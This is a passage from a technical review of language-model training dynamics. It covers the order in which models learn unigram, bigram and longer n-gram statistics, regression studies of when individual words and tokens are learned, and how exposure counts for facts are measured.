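with the sum running over every token w in the vocabulary. This is the average number of extra bits of surprisal that result from using p to predict tokens drawn from q. Suppose that a language has four words with frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and that an untrained model gives each word a probability of 1/4. The divergence from the unigram model is then 0.25 bits, and it falls to zero once the model has learned the four frequencies. The other common measure is the correlation between the log-probabilities that the two models give to the words that actually occur.

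In a typical run, the divergence from the unigram model falls and then rises. The rise has to come eventually, because a good model gives "hand" a high probability after "on the other" and the unigram model doesn't. The fall is more informative because, at the lowest point, the language model's predictions are closer to raw token frequencies than good predictions would be.

### Unigrams first, then bigrams

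Chang and Bergen first noticed this in the learning curves of single words. Each curve began at the surprisal of random guessing, and many then moved towards the surprisal under a unigram model, which uses only token frequencies, even when that surprisal was higher. "Lollipop" is so rare that the unigram model gives it a lower probability than random guessing does, so the predictions of "lollipop" got worse early in training before they improved.

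To check the pattern beyond their list of words, they measured the average divergence on about 16,000 held-out sequences for two transformers and two LSTMs, an older recurrent type of network. All four networks approached the unigram model, then moved away from it while still approaching the bigram model, and later moved away from the bigram model too.

The networks' divergence from the bigram model began to fall during the unigram phase, but hardly any of that early fall came from learning bigrams. For the networks that read from left to right, the unigram model is on average 3.86 bits from the bigram model, so a network that has learned only token frequencies will also be about 3.86 bits away. The networks' divergence did fall to roughly that level. It then kept falling after the networks had started to diverge from the unigram model, which is the evidence that they were learning bigrams.

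A bigram phase is not very surprising in an LSTM, which processes tokens one after another. But nothing in the design of Chang and Bergen's transformers favoured the previous token, because the parameters that encoded each token's position started out random. Chang and Bergen suggest that the two phases may follow from the prediction task itself.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, repeated the test on two Pythia models, using a unigram distribution from Wikipedia articles. The 410-million-parameter model came closest to that distribution at step 256, and the 1-billion-parameter model at step 128. Pythia trains for 143,000 steps, so both turning points fell within the first 0.2 percent of training.

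They also trained linear probes, which are simple readouts of a network's internal activity, to recover each token's unigram log-probability. The probes still worked well after the models' output moved away from the unigram distribution. So the rising divergence means only that the models stopped predicting from token frequencies alone, not that they lost those frequencies.

### The distributional simplicity bias

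Researchers first studied the distributional simplicity bias in image classifiers, where low-order statistics are easy to define. The first-order statistics, or moments, of a set of images are the average values of each pixel, and the second-order moments describe how pairs of pixels vary together. Maria Refinetti and colleagues trained networks on synthetic datasets that matched more and more of the real data's moments. They found that early in training, these networks did about as well on real data as networks trained on real data. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) did the reverse, training on real data and testing on synthetic data.

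Tokens have no numerical value like the brightness of a pixel, so Belrose and colleagues first had to work out what the moments of a text are. They proved that the moments are n-gram frequencies. The argument goes in steps:

1. Give every token in the vocabulary its own slot, and write each token as a row of zeros with a 1 in its slot. Write a sequence by laying these rows end to end.
2. Take the slot for "the" in the first position and average it over many sequences. The result is the share of sequences that start with "the", which is a unigram frequency.
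3. Multiply that slot by the slot for "cat" in the second position. The product is 1 if a sequence starts with "the cat" and 0 otherwise, so its average is a bigram frequency.
4. In the same way, the average product of k slots is the frequency of a particular combination of k tokens.

If 6 in 10 sequences start with "the", 5 in 10 have "cat" as the second token and 4 in 10 start with "the cat", the second moment is 0.4. If the tokens were independent, it would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The difference of 0.1 is the covariance, which measures how much more often the two tokens occur together than by chance.

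A language model doesn't work on these rows directly. It multiplies each row by a matrix to get a shorter list of numbers, the token's embedding. Each number in the embedding is a weighted sum of slots, so a product of k such numbers is a weighted sum of products of k slots. It follows that two bodies of text with the same n-gram frequencies up to order k also have the same embedding moments up to order k. (Strictly, the theorem also covers combinations with gaps, such as "the" and "dog" with any word in between. The experiments left these out because there are too many of them.)

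Belrose and colleagues generated text from n-gram models of Pythia's training corpus and measured Pythia's loss on it at each checkpoint. Bigram text matches the corpus in how often each pair of adjacent tokens occurs but is otherwise as random as possible. A model that predicts only from the previous token does well on such text, but one that relies on grammar or topic makes confident mistakes.

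The loss on unigram text reached its minimum before the loss on bigram text did. Both minimums came between steps 64 and 256, and both losses then rose until about step 1,000. Different random seeds gave almost the same curves. The loss on 3-gram text levelled off at about that stage, but neither it nor the loss on 4-gram text rose, so this test gives clear evidence of separate phases only for unigrams and bigrams.

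After step 1,000, the losses on unigram and bigram text fell again. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, the use of earlier parts of a text to predict later parts. In the largest Pythia model, predictions improved over the course of a sequence at late checkpoints but not at early ones. A late checkpoint can therefore predict bigram text well without returning to bigram prediction on ordinary text.

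Counting n-grams soon becomes impractical as n grows. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, got further by instead limiting how many tokens can interact at once. In a model with degree-2 interactions, each other word in a passage separately raises or lowers the score of every candidate for a missing word, and the model adds up these effects. With degree 3, a pair of words can also have a joint effect, such as "not" and "happy" together making "sad" more likely. The interacting words can be anywhere in the passage, while the words in an n-gram must be adjacent.

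They built networks in which L layers allow interactions up to degree 2^(L−1) + 1, so networks with 2, 4 and 6 layers allow interactions up to degree 3, 9 and 33. They trained these networks on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and then used them to rewrite held-out stories one token at a time. The rewritten stories, which they call clones, imitate the originals but contain interactions only up to the chosen degree. They then trained an ordinary transformer on the original stories and tested it on the clones throughout training.

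The transformer's loss on the degree-3 clone hardly changed after 10,000 steps. On the degree-9 clone, it stopped improving after about 30,000 steps, and on the degree-33 clone it was still improving at 100,000. This transformer was trained to fill in missing words. A small GPT-style model trained to predict the next token showed the same sequence. Rende and colleagues acknowledge that their rewriting procedure may have left some unintended correlations in the clones.

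### The same phases in three architectures

The broadest comparison with n-gram models is *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen tested whether the phases depend on the type of network. They trained transformers, Mamba state-space models and RWKV, a modern recurrent network, each with 130 to 169 million parameters. Their 18 training runs produced 1,314 checkpoints. For a given random seed, all three architectures received the same text in the same order, about 2 billion tokens of OpenWebText. They also included Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and two sizes of GPT-2, all trained by other groups.

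They tested every checkpoint on words in sentences from the web, leaving out any sentence that appeared in the models' training data. They also computed each word's n-gram probability for n from 1 to 5, using counts from the model's training corpus. Where a long sequence never occurred, they fell back on a shorter one.

In every model, the correlation with unigram log-probability peaked first, and the peaks for longer n-grams followed in order of n. As the correlation with longer n-grams grew, the correlation with shorter ones fell. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities from any two of the 18 runs had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when the architectures differed. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen note that earlier studies had found the same shift towards longer n-grams. These include *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* by Leshem Choshen and colleagues (2022)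 and a 2024 study by Tyler Chang and colleagues, which followed five GPT-2 runs up to n = 5.

Model size made little difference to how closely models matched the longer n-grams by the end of training, but large models moved further away from the shorter ones than small models did. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen suggest that small models may rely on short n-grams because they lack the capacity for anything better. This would fit if small models learn only the more frequent patterns, but it would fit equally well if they learn only the simpler ones.

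In a second experiment, they predicted each model's log-probability for a word from a weighted sum of three quantities:

log p(word) ≈ a + b₁ × unigram log-probability + b₂ × 5-gram log-probability + b₃ × similarity

Similarity here means how close the word's meaning is to the average meaning of the preceding words, measured with word vectors from a separate model. The unigram weight b₁ rose sharply at the start of training, while b₂ stayed at or slightly below zero. Then b₁ fell and b₂ rose, and after that both changed slowly.

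The paper's headline result is that these three quantities explain up to 98 percent of the variance in the models' predictions. That figure comes from early in training, when the unigram weight peaked and the share of variance explained ranged from 86 to 98 percent across models, so it mostly shows that the models were predicting little more than word frequency. The share then fell steeply, though it stayed above 50 percent even for the largest models. The largest models had the biggest drop late in training, when they were already outperforming small models on standard benchmarks.

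The unigram weight never fell to zero. Models continued to give common words higher probabilities than the 5-gram model alone would predict, and small models did so more than large ones. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen interpret this as a lasting bias towards frequent words. Some of the effect may instead come from errors in the 5-gram estimates. If a four-word context has occurred only twice, the words that followed it are a poor guide to what comes next, so a good predictor would also use overall word frequency and would show a positive unigram weight.

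### Three explanations for the order

An n-gram's frequency depends partly on its length, because a trigram can never be more frequent than either of the bigrams inside it. The number of possible n-grams also grows exponentially with n. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion bigrams and 125 trillion trigrams. A corpus of 10 billion tokens could contain each possible bigram four times on average, but at most 0.008 percent of the possible trigrams.

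A model learns to predict the next token from examples of what follows each context. A Pythia training step covers about 2 million tokens, and the model can use all of them to learn how often each token occurs overall. They provide an average of 40 examples for each of the 50,000 possible preceding tokens, but fewer than one example per thousand of the 2.5 billion possible preceding pairs. If a network needed a fixed number of examples for each context, it would mostly learn unigram statistics first, then bigrams, then trigrams, because shorter contexts occur more often.

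That explanation works poorly for the earliest phases. A single step's two million tokens are plenty for estimating the frequencies of common words, yet the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model took about 128 steps to come closest to the unigram distribution. By then it had seen some 250 million tokens, or an average of about 5,000 examples for each possible preceding token, so it evidently needed more parameter updates rather than more examples. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen's results also suggest this. Their OpenWebText models saw about a quarter as many tokens per step as Pythia but generally entered the phases in fewer steps, and so after less than a quarter as much text. This shows that no fixed number of tokens triggers each phase, although the number of examples may still have an effect, since the two groups of models differ in other ways too.

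Another possibility is that low-order statistics are simpler for networks to represent. A network can store token frequencies as one number per token, which it adds to its output regardless of the input. For bigrams, it needs a mapping from the current token to the next. For trigrams, it must also retrieve information about the previous token and combine it with information about the current one.

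Rende and colleagues created this kind of ordering in a synthetic language with ten tokens. Rules involving only four-way interactions generated each 20-token sequence. The loss of a three-layer network first levelled off near that of the best pairwise approximation, then near that of the best three-way approximation, and the network learned the four-way interactions only after that. Sparse data is a less likely cause here than in English, because if tokens were evenly spread, any given three tokens in three given positions would occur together in about 26 of the 25,600 training sequences, and the network went through those sequences many times.

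Their equations for a simplified two-layer network suggest a reason. The last layer's weights act directly on the input tokens, so they start to grow immediately. The gradient for the first layer's weights is proportional to the weights of both layers, so it stays tiny while those are small. The solvable model of skill learning starts slowly for the same reason. But the network in this experiment builds higher-order interactions by repeated squaring, which ordinary transformers don't do, so the result shows only that the order can arise this way.

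The remaining explanation is that learning low-order statistics reduces the loss more. Belrose and colleagues write the expected loss as a series in which each term is a moment of the data times a derivative of the loss, divided by a factorial that grows with the order. The low-order terms account for most of the loss at the start of training, so gradient descent plausibly acts on them first. They offer this as an intuition rather than a proof.

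The loss explanation is compatible with a role for frequency, because contexts that occur more often contribute more to the average loss. Frequency likewise makes a skill more useful in the quantization model. Simplicity is, in principle, easier than loss to distinguish from frequency, since a rare bigram is still simpler than a common trigram.

### How much context a given amount of data supports

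*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the benefit of longer contexts from the amount of training data. The theory starts from the idea that a model cannot use a token c positions back until it has enough data to detect that tokens at that distance are related at all.

They measure the relation with the covariance from the "the cat" example, now computed for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary at a distance of c. This gives a large table, and its largest singular value (the size of its strongest single pattern) serves as the strength of the signal. In natural text, the signal weakens with distance roughly as a power law:

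signal ∝ c^−β

With D training tokens, random sampling error in the table is proportional to D^−1/2. The signal stands out from the noise as long as c^−β is larger than D^−1/2, up to a constant. The longest usable context, c*, is the distance at which the two are equal:

c* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

The other ingredient is the value of context for prediction. Let H(c) be the average surprisal of the best possible predictor that sees only the previous c tokens. As c grows, H(c) falls towards a limit H∞, again roughly as a power law:

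H(c) − H∞ ∝ c^−γ

If a model quickly learns to make good use of all the context within its reach, its loss is close to H(c*). Substituting c* into the last formula gives

excess loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

Both exponents are properties of the text. Cagnetta and colleagues measured β by counting pairs of tokens. They could not measure γ by counting, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with c. Instead, they trained models on more and more data and recorded how the loss depended on the amount of context. Several transformer designs gave consistent values. The last two columns of the table follow from the formulas.

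| Corpus | γ | β | Predicted exponent γ/(2β) | Usable context with ten times the data | Excess loss with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 3.7 times as long | 65% of before |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | 3.4 times as long | 72% of before |

The losses of models trained on different amounts of text fell at about the predicted rates, even though the researchers had not fitted the exponent to those losses. The exponent is less certain for WikiText (0.141 ± 0.025), partly because its correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond. The theory also predicts that models need c^(2β) times as much data to use a context of length c, and that the loss curves for different context lengths coincide after rescaling by that factor and by c^−γ. The curves approximately coincided on both corpora. This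 match supports the theory more strongly than a power law alone would, because the quantization model also predicts a power law.

The assumption that models quickly learn to use the context within reach may not hold for every architecture. Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for shallow networks and n-gram models. They checked it directly for one transformer trained on TinyStories, at context lengths of up to 12 tokens, and found that the loss at each length approached its limit faster than the overall loss fell.

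In this theory, models learn to use longer contexts later because doing so takes more data, and the frequency of particular n-grams has no direct effect. With the TinyStories value of β, going from one preceding token to two multiplies the data requirement by only 2^1.76, or about 3.4. If every context needed its own examples, the requirement would grow by a factor of roughly 50,000, because there would be 50,000 times as many contexts. A deep network presumably needs so little extra data because it treats similar contexts alike, so that examples of "two dogs" also help with "three dogs". Frequency does have an indirect effect. Common tokens contribute most of the signal because the covariance of two tokens can never exceed the frequency of the rarer one.

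The measurements also lend some support to the loss explanation. If the power law for TinyStories held from the first token of context onwards, a second token would remove about 20 percent of the excess loss, a third another 10 percent and a fourth another 6 percent. The first few added tokens would therefore reduce the loss most, and short contexts also need the least data.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained a separate model for each amount of data, so their curves don't show the course of a single run. In a run that uses each text once, the number of tokens seen so far would limit the usable context, but a network that has had too few updates might take longer to reach that limit. The theory fits the observation that models learn to predict tokens earlier if those tokens require little context. The usable contexts in these experiments extended to a few tens of tokens, and it remains open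 whether the same laws hold for models trained on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

The checkpoint studies report averages over many positions in a text, which can show a unigram phase followed by a bigram phase even if each context follows its own schedule. Suppose a network needs 100 examples of any context to learn what follows it, "of the" makes up 0.5 percent of all token pairs, and "ocelot" is one token in 10 million. If only the number of examples matters, the network learns what follows "of the" after 20,000 tokens and what follows "ocelot" after a billion. It would learn a trigram statistic long before a bigram statistic, although the average over all contexts would still move from bigrams to trigrams.

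One could therefore compare one-token and two-token contexts that occur equally often, and record when a model's predictions come to match the n-gram probabilities after each. If the model still learned the two-token contexts later, frequency could not explain the delay. If the contexts were also matched on how much learning them reduces the loss, simplicity would be the main remaining explanation. To separate the effect of the number of examples from that of the number of updates, one could train the same network on the same text with different batch sizes and check whether the phases begin at the same token count or at the same step.

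Synthetic text allows sharper tests of whether the phases depend on loss reduction. In the parity subtasks of the quantization experiments, knowing two of the three relevant bits doesn't help predict the answer, so learning pairwise statistics doesn't reduce the loss. If the phases depend on loss reduction, a model trained on a language built on the same principle should have no bigram phase. For more realistic text, *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) provides tree-grams, which are trainable n-gram models with separate controls for the length of the context and for the model's capacity, which limits how complex the dependence on that context can be. Trained on TinyStories, tree-grams predict about as well as any model can from contexts of up to roughly 8 tokens.

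An experimenter could use tree-grams to generate several corpora with the same context length but different capacities, and train ordinary transformers on them. If the transformers began to benefit from longer contexts earlier on the simpler corpora, even for contexts that were equally frequent in all of them, simplicity would affect the order of learning separately from frequency. Das and colleagues used their generated text to tune learning rates and study fine-tuning, and they report losses at the end of training rather than the order in which the transformers learned.

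## Regression studies of when words and tokens are learned

Comparisons with n-gram models average over thousands of tokens, so they can't show why a model learns one word before another. To study this, researchers assign each word an acquisition time and use regression to predict it from a weighted sum of the word's properties, such as frequency and length. They usually measure success with R², the share of the variation in acquisition times that the prediction accounts for. R² is 1 if the prediction is exact and 0 if it is no better than guessing the average time for every word.

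### Words that children also learn

Chang and Bergen began this line of work by adapting a measure from developmental psychology, where a word's age of acquisition is the age at which half of children say it, according to their parents. For a network, they used the logarithm of the training step at which the word's surprisal crosses their halfway cutoff. They measured this for 611 words in each of four networks. GPT-2 and one LSTM processed text from left to right, while the other LSTM and BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, used the text on both sides. They trained all four for a million steps on about 850 million tokens of books and Wikipedia articles.

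The regression had five predictors, all of which help predict when children learn a word: the word's log frequency, the average length of the sequences that contain it, its number of letters, its concreteness as rated by people, and its lexical class (such as noun, verb or function word). Log frequency alone gave an R² of 0.91 to 0.94 in the four networks, and all five predictors gave 0.92 to 0.95. For children, word frequency in speech addressed to them alone gave an R² of 0.01, and all five predictors gave 0.43.

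The other four predictors therefore add only about 0.01 to R² for the networks. By itself, that doesn't show that frequency is responsible, because any variation it shares with the other predictors is attributed to frequency if frequency is entered first. The correlations between the predictors are better evidence. Suppose that concreteness alone determined when a network learned a word, and that frequency was only correlated with concreteness. Frequency could then predict acquisition time no better than it predicts concreteness. The correlation between the two is −0.64, so the R² for frequency would be at most 0.41. For word length, the limit would be 0.24. A hidden property that fully explained the result would need a correlation of at least 0.95 with log frequency. Few properties of words are that closely correlated with frequency, though a combination of several might be.

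A high R² also doesn't show how steeply acquisition time depends on frequency. If a word ten times rarer took ten times as long to learn, as in the 1/p theories, the words would lie along a line with a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes. If it took only twice as long, which is closer to what the theories predict for Adam, the line would be flatter, but R² could be just as high. Chang and Bergen report the direction of each effect but not the slope, so their result supports the claim that frequency predicts learning order but doesn't show which theory of timing is right.

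Some other predictors had significant effects after the regression adjusted for frequency. All the networks except the left-to-right LSTM learned words later if those words tended to occur in long sequences, perhaps because complicated contexts are harder to learn from. All four networks learned long words earlier than short ones, although they have no access to spelling. Chang and Bergen suspect this is because short words tend to have more meanings. GPT-2 and the left-to-right LSTM learned nouns and function words later than verbs and adjectives. These effects look like differences in difficulty, but they account for very little of the variation in when the networks learned these 611 words.

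The first words the networks learned, such as "a", "and" and "for", were all among the most frequent 3 percent, and the last, such as "giraffe" and "popsicle", were all among the least frequent 15 percent. Children start with words like "baby", "ball" and "bye", and unlike the networks, they learn concrete words earlier. The R² of 0.01 understates the importance of frequency for children, because they hear function words such as "if" very often but say them late, which masks the benefit of frequency among other words. In the regression with all five predictors, which takes lexical class into account, children did learn frequent words significantly earlier. The comparison also uses the words that children say but the words that networks predict, and the two groups learned from very different language.

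### A million tokens in context

A word can be easy to predict in one sentence and nearly impossible to predict in another, which an average over hundreds of sentences hides. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2024), Chang, Tu and Bergen therefore estimated when a model learned each individual occurrence of a token. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters five times on 5.1 billion tokens of web text, changing the random initial weights and the order of the text each time. At each of 222 checkpoints, they measured the surprisal of the same million held-out tokens, each in its own context.

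The surprisal curve for a single token can rise as well as fall, so a sigmoid often fits it badly. Chang and colleagues fitted a flexible curve with 25 straight segments and counted the token as learned at the first point where this curve got halfway from the surprisal of random guessing to its minimum. They also recorded the average surprisal over the last quarter of training, how much it fluctuated in that period, how much the curves differed between runs, and the amount of forgetting, measured as the sum of all the rises along the fitted curve.

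They predicted each property from six features of the text: the token's log frequency, the part of its probability under a 5-gram model that frequency doesn't already predict, the length of the context, the average frequency of the tokens in the context, the variety of contexts in which the token occurs, and its part of speech. The table gives the share of the variation that these features explained.

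| Property of the learning curve | Token frequency alone | Added by 5-gram probability | All six predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition time | 76.3% | 0.1% | 78.1% |
| Final surprisal | 26.8% | 32.5% | 61.2% |
| Fluctuation late in training | 24.8% | 5.0% | 31.5% |
| Difference between runs | 19.5% | 4.2% | 28.1% |
| Forgetting | 8.3% | 14.9% | 27.2% |

Models learned frequent tokens earlier, predicted them better by the end of training, and forgot them less. They learned tokens slightly later after long contexts, and slightly earlier after contexts made up of common words. They learned nouns later than verbs, adjectives and adverbs. But the predictors other than frequency and 5-gram probability added less than 2 percentage points to the variation explained in acquisition time.

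Frequency explains less here than in the study of 611 words, which makes sense because averaging over many sentences removes most of the variation due to context. It is also a much better guide to when a model learns a token than to whether the model later forgets it. For forgetting, the frequency of the local phrase matters more than the frequency of the token. (A rise in surprisal need not mean that the model got worse. A model that stops predicting from raw token frequencies will give some common tokens lower probabilities, often rightly.)

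The learning curves were very similar across runs. In the median case, a token's curve in one run was closer to the same token's curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93 percent of other tokens. Some curves dropped or rose suddenly at about the same step in all five runs, even though the text was in a different order in each. No particular passage could have caused these changes, so Chang and colleagues argue that the state of the network must have changed first, and that some abilities depend on earlier ones. The evidence does not establish that abilities depend on earlier ones, because a sudden late drop can happen without any prerequisite, as it does in the solvable model of skill learning.

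### How a surprisal cutoff favours frequent words

In the table, a token's probability under a 5-gram model is a great help in predicting how well the language model finally predicts the token but, puzzlingly, almost no help in predicting when the model learns it. The small effect on timing was also in the unexpected direction, since models seemed to learn tokens slightly later if the preceding words made them more likely.

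Chang and colleagues trace this to tokens that models never learn. They looked at 122 tokens that were in both the least probable 1 percent under the 5-gram model and the earliest 1 percent to be counted as learned. For 89 percent of these tokens, surprisal reached its minimum within the first thousand of a million training steps and then rose substantially. For 96 percent, surprisal never fell more than 5 percent below the level of random guessing. The cutoff depends on each token's own minimum surprisal, so if that minimum is barely better than guessing, a tiny early improvement is enough to cross it.

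The same thing can happen in a milder form with ordinary words. Suppose that "course" makes up one token in 4,000, which gives it a surprisal of 12 bits for a model that has learned only token frequencies. Random guessing among 50,000 tokens gives 15.6 bits. After "in due", the model's surprisal for "course" eventually falls to 2 bits, so the cutoff is 8.8 bits, and the model can reach it only by learning the phrase. After "she signed up for the", the surprisal falls only to 10 bits, so the cutoff is 12.8 bits, and the model reaches it as soon as it has learned how common "course" is. The regression therefore treats learning a phrase and learning a token frequency as the same kind of event.

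The early unigram stage therefore favours frequent words. Learning a very common word's frequency can be enough to cross the cutoff, but a rare word's unigram level is far above it. The table below illustrates how large the difference can be. The random-guessing level of 14.9 bits and the minimum of 4.4 bits for the word "for" were measured in Chang and Bergen's networks, and the other values are invented.

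| Word | Share of tokens | Surprisal from frequency alone | Minimum | Cutoff | Improvement from context needed to cross the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "for" | 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 4.4 bits | 9.65 bits | none |
| A fairly common word | 1 in 8,000 | 13.0 bits | 6 bits | 10.45 bits | 36% |
| A rare word | 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits | 8 bits | 11.45 bits | 71% |

The last column shows what fraction of the gap between the frequency-only level and the minimum the model must close before the word counts as learned. Even if the model learned to use context at the same pace for all three words after the unigram stage, the criterion would still count the more frequent words as learned earlier, because rarer words need more contextual learning to meet it. This may account for some of the R² of 0.91 to 0.94, but the published results don't show how much.

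Chang and Bergen also tried cutoffs at every 10 percent between random guessing and the minimum, and nearly all the significant effects kept their direction. A cutoff at 90 percent would remove much of the problem. For the word "for", that cutoff would be 5.45 bits, which a model cannot reach from frequency alone if the word makes up 1 percent of the text. But they do not report how much of the variation frequency explained at each cutoff. A more direct remedy would be to start the scale at the unigram level and count a word as learned once the model has made half of its eventual improvement over that level.

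A further difficulty is that a word's minimum surprisal also depends on its frequency. In Chang and Bergen's networks, the correlation between minimum surprisal and acquisition time was 0.88 to 0.92, but it fell to between 0.22 and 0.46 after they adjusted both for frequency. How well a finished model predicts a word is therefore a poor guide to when the model learned it. Two words of the same frequency can end up with the same surprisal even if their surprisal changed quite differently during training.

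### Learning times in a larger model

In the largest study of single tokens, Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, including books, research papers, mathematics and code. They used a different criterion for learning time, the midpoint of a sigmoid fitted to the token's loss. The sigmoid can also rise, since the loss increases when the model forgets the token. The average of the fitted curves closely matched the model's validation loss, so the sigmoids describe the training run well as a whole, even though single curves are noisy.

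This method takes the upper plateau from the data instead of from random guessing. If the first checkpoint comes after the unigram stage, the plateau roughly equals the surprisal from frequency alone, which removes the bias towards frequent words. If the first checkpoint is earlier, the biggest drop in surprisal for a common token may still come when the model learns that the token is common.

Wang and colleagues grouped the tokens and compared the groups' average learning times. Average learning time fell steeply as token frequency rose, apart from small local fluctuations. It increased steadily with the amount of context that the model needed to reach 90 percent of its full performance, and was still increasing among tokens that needed more than 256 preceding tokens. The model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first, then those from mathematics and factual knowledge,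 and finally those from reasoning, question answering and code, with code last. The median size of the drop in every type of text was within 5 percent of the overall median, so the types differed mainly in when the drop came.

These are averages for one predictor at a time, and such averages can look impressive even if the predictor explains very little about single tokens. For example, ten equally large frequency groups might have average learning times of 10,000, 11,000 and so on up to 19,000 steps. Frequency group would explain 89 percent of the variation in learning time if the standard deviation within each group were 1,000 steps, but only 8 percent if it were 10,000. A plot of the ten averages would be the same in both cases.

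The groupings also overlap. Code could be learned late because of its share of the corpus, because it contains rare tokens such as variable names, or because programs require long contexts, since a function may use a name defined a hundred lines earlier. Separating these explanations would require predicting each token's learning time from its frequency, the context it needs and its type of text together. That should be possible, because Wang and colleagues have released the loss curves of a million tokens. They varied difficulty separately from frequency only in synthetic arithmetic.

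### Recognising a word and using it correctly

All of these studies judge whether a model has learned a word by how well it predicts the word in a suitable sentence. A person who knows a word can also recognize it as a word when they see it alone. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025), in *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, tested language models on this ability with lexical decision, a task from psychology. They took 1,000 frequent and 1,000 rare English words and generated a plausible non-word from each, such as "monding" from "sending". A model passes an item if it gives the real word a higher probability than the non-word.

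They presented each pair in three settings: after a single space, in a sentence where the real word fits, and in an unrelated sentence where it doesn't. The accuracies below are for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model at the end of training.

| Setting | Frequent words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| After a single space | 87.5% | 83.2% |
| In a fitting sentence | 97.7% | 97.9% |
| In an unrelated sentence | 76.6% | 83.8% |

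Frequency helps in the first setting, makes no difference in the second and hurts in the third. Bunzeck and Zarrieß suggest that Pythia's predictions depend strongly on where common words usually appear, so it gives an invented word a higher probability than a common word in the wrong place. Whether a model does better on frequent words therefore depends on the test, even when the model and the words stay the same.

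Pythia reads subwords, which are pieces of words that a tokenizer chooses for efficiency. Small models that read single characters did much better. One with fewer than half a million parameters, trained on 10 million words, recognised 97.6 percent of frequent words and 83.0 percent of rare ones when the words followed a single space. The character models also learned in a clearer order, with frequent words first, rare words a little later, and then grammar. In subword models, scores for words and grammar rose together. The small subword models that Bunzeck and Zarrieß trained at first preferred non-words, and favoured real words only after the first 10 percent of training.

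However, the single-space setting is unusual for a subword model, which may partly explain the low scores. A subword version of GPT-2 scored 36 percent on frequent words and 79 percent on rare ones. A model that couldn't distinguish frequent words from non-words would score about 50 percent, so something else must have pushed it towards the non-words. The frequencies also come from general collections of English, not from the models' training text. The results are good evidence that low surprisal in context doesn't guarantee that a model can recognise a word, but they are less reliable for estimating how much frequency matters for recognition.

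Another approach tests whether a model uses rare words correctly. Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025), in *LongTail-Swap*, built tests from the training text of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on 10 million or 100 million words. They sorted nouns and verbs by how often they occurred in that text, from once to more than 512 times. They had a large language model write correct sentences with these words, then swapped the words between sentences to make incorrect ones, such as a boat sleeping on a mat and a cat sailing on the sea. They tested 16 finished models, eight trained on each amount of text.

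On this test of meaning, accuracy rose with word frequency in perfect rank order. In the models trained on 10 million words, it was 32 percentage points higher for the most frequent words than for those seen once. The difference was only 13 points on subject-verb agreement, as in "the strategist analyzes" against "the strategists analyzes". In the models trained on 100 million words, the rank correlation between frequency and agreement scores averaged 0.48 and was not statistically significant. Algayres and colleagues suggest that if the tokenizer splits off the plural "-s", a model can check agreement without knowing the noun. The relevant frequency would then be that of the ending, which is common even when the noun is rare.

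Models trained on more text also did better on rare words that occurred the same number of times, even though a word that occurs four times in 100 million words is relatively ten times rarer than one that occurs four times in 10 million. This suggests that a word's own frequency is not all that matters. The likely explanation is indirect evidence, since a model that knows more about the surrounding words can learn more from each sentence containing the rare word.

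The apparent influence of frequency depended heavily on the design of the test. Algayres and colleagues used groups of four sentences, in which each target word appears once correctly and once incorrectly, so that a model can't gain by preferring the more common word. When they scored single pairs of sentences instead, the rank correlation between frequency and agreement scores in the 10-million-word models fell from 0.90 to −0.18.

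They then sorted the sentence pairs in BLiMP, a standard grammar test, by the frequency of the words that differ within each pair. The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.89 with frequencies from the 10-million-word corpus, but only 0.29 with frequencies from the 100-million-word corpus and models trained on it. They attribute the low figure to the very uneven spread of pairs across frequency groups and types of grammar. In the larger corpus, nearly 45,000 pairs fall in the most frequent group and fewer than 300 in each of the three rarest, so the accuracies for rare words are unreliable.

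The uneven spread also casts doubt on the 0.89. In the smaller corpus, two families of constructions make up 63 percent of the pairs in the rarest group but less than 1 percent in the most frequent group. One family concerns phrases from which a question word can't move, and the other words like "ever" that need a negative or similar context. If these constructions are harder for models than simple agreement, accuracy would rise with word frequency even if frequency itself had no effect.

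## Exposure counts for facts, over training and across model sizes

Facts are easier to count than constructions or skills, because a fact usually connects two things that have names. Researchers can count the passages that mention both Kampala and Uganda, for example, to track the fact that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. They can also test a model on this fact by asking for the capital of Uganda, a question it can rarely answer just by knowing which words are common.

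### Where the counts go wrong

A passage can be a sentence, a document or something in between. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) counts sentences in English Wikipedia. Any sentence that contains both "Boeing 747" and "Boeing Commercial Airplanes", or a known alias of either, counts as an exposure to the fact that Boeing makes the 747, even if the sentence is about a crash investigation in which Boeing took part. If an article names the plane in one sentence and its maker in the next, neither sentence counts. Counting documents would include this article, but also many long documents that mention the two names pages apart and never connect them.

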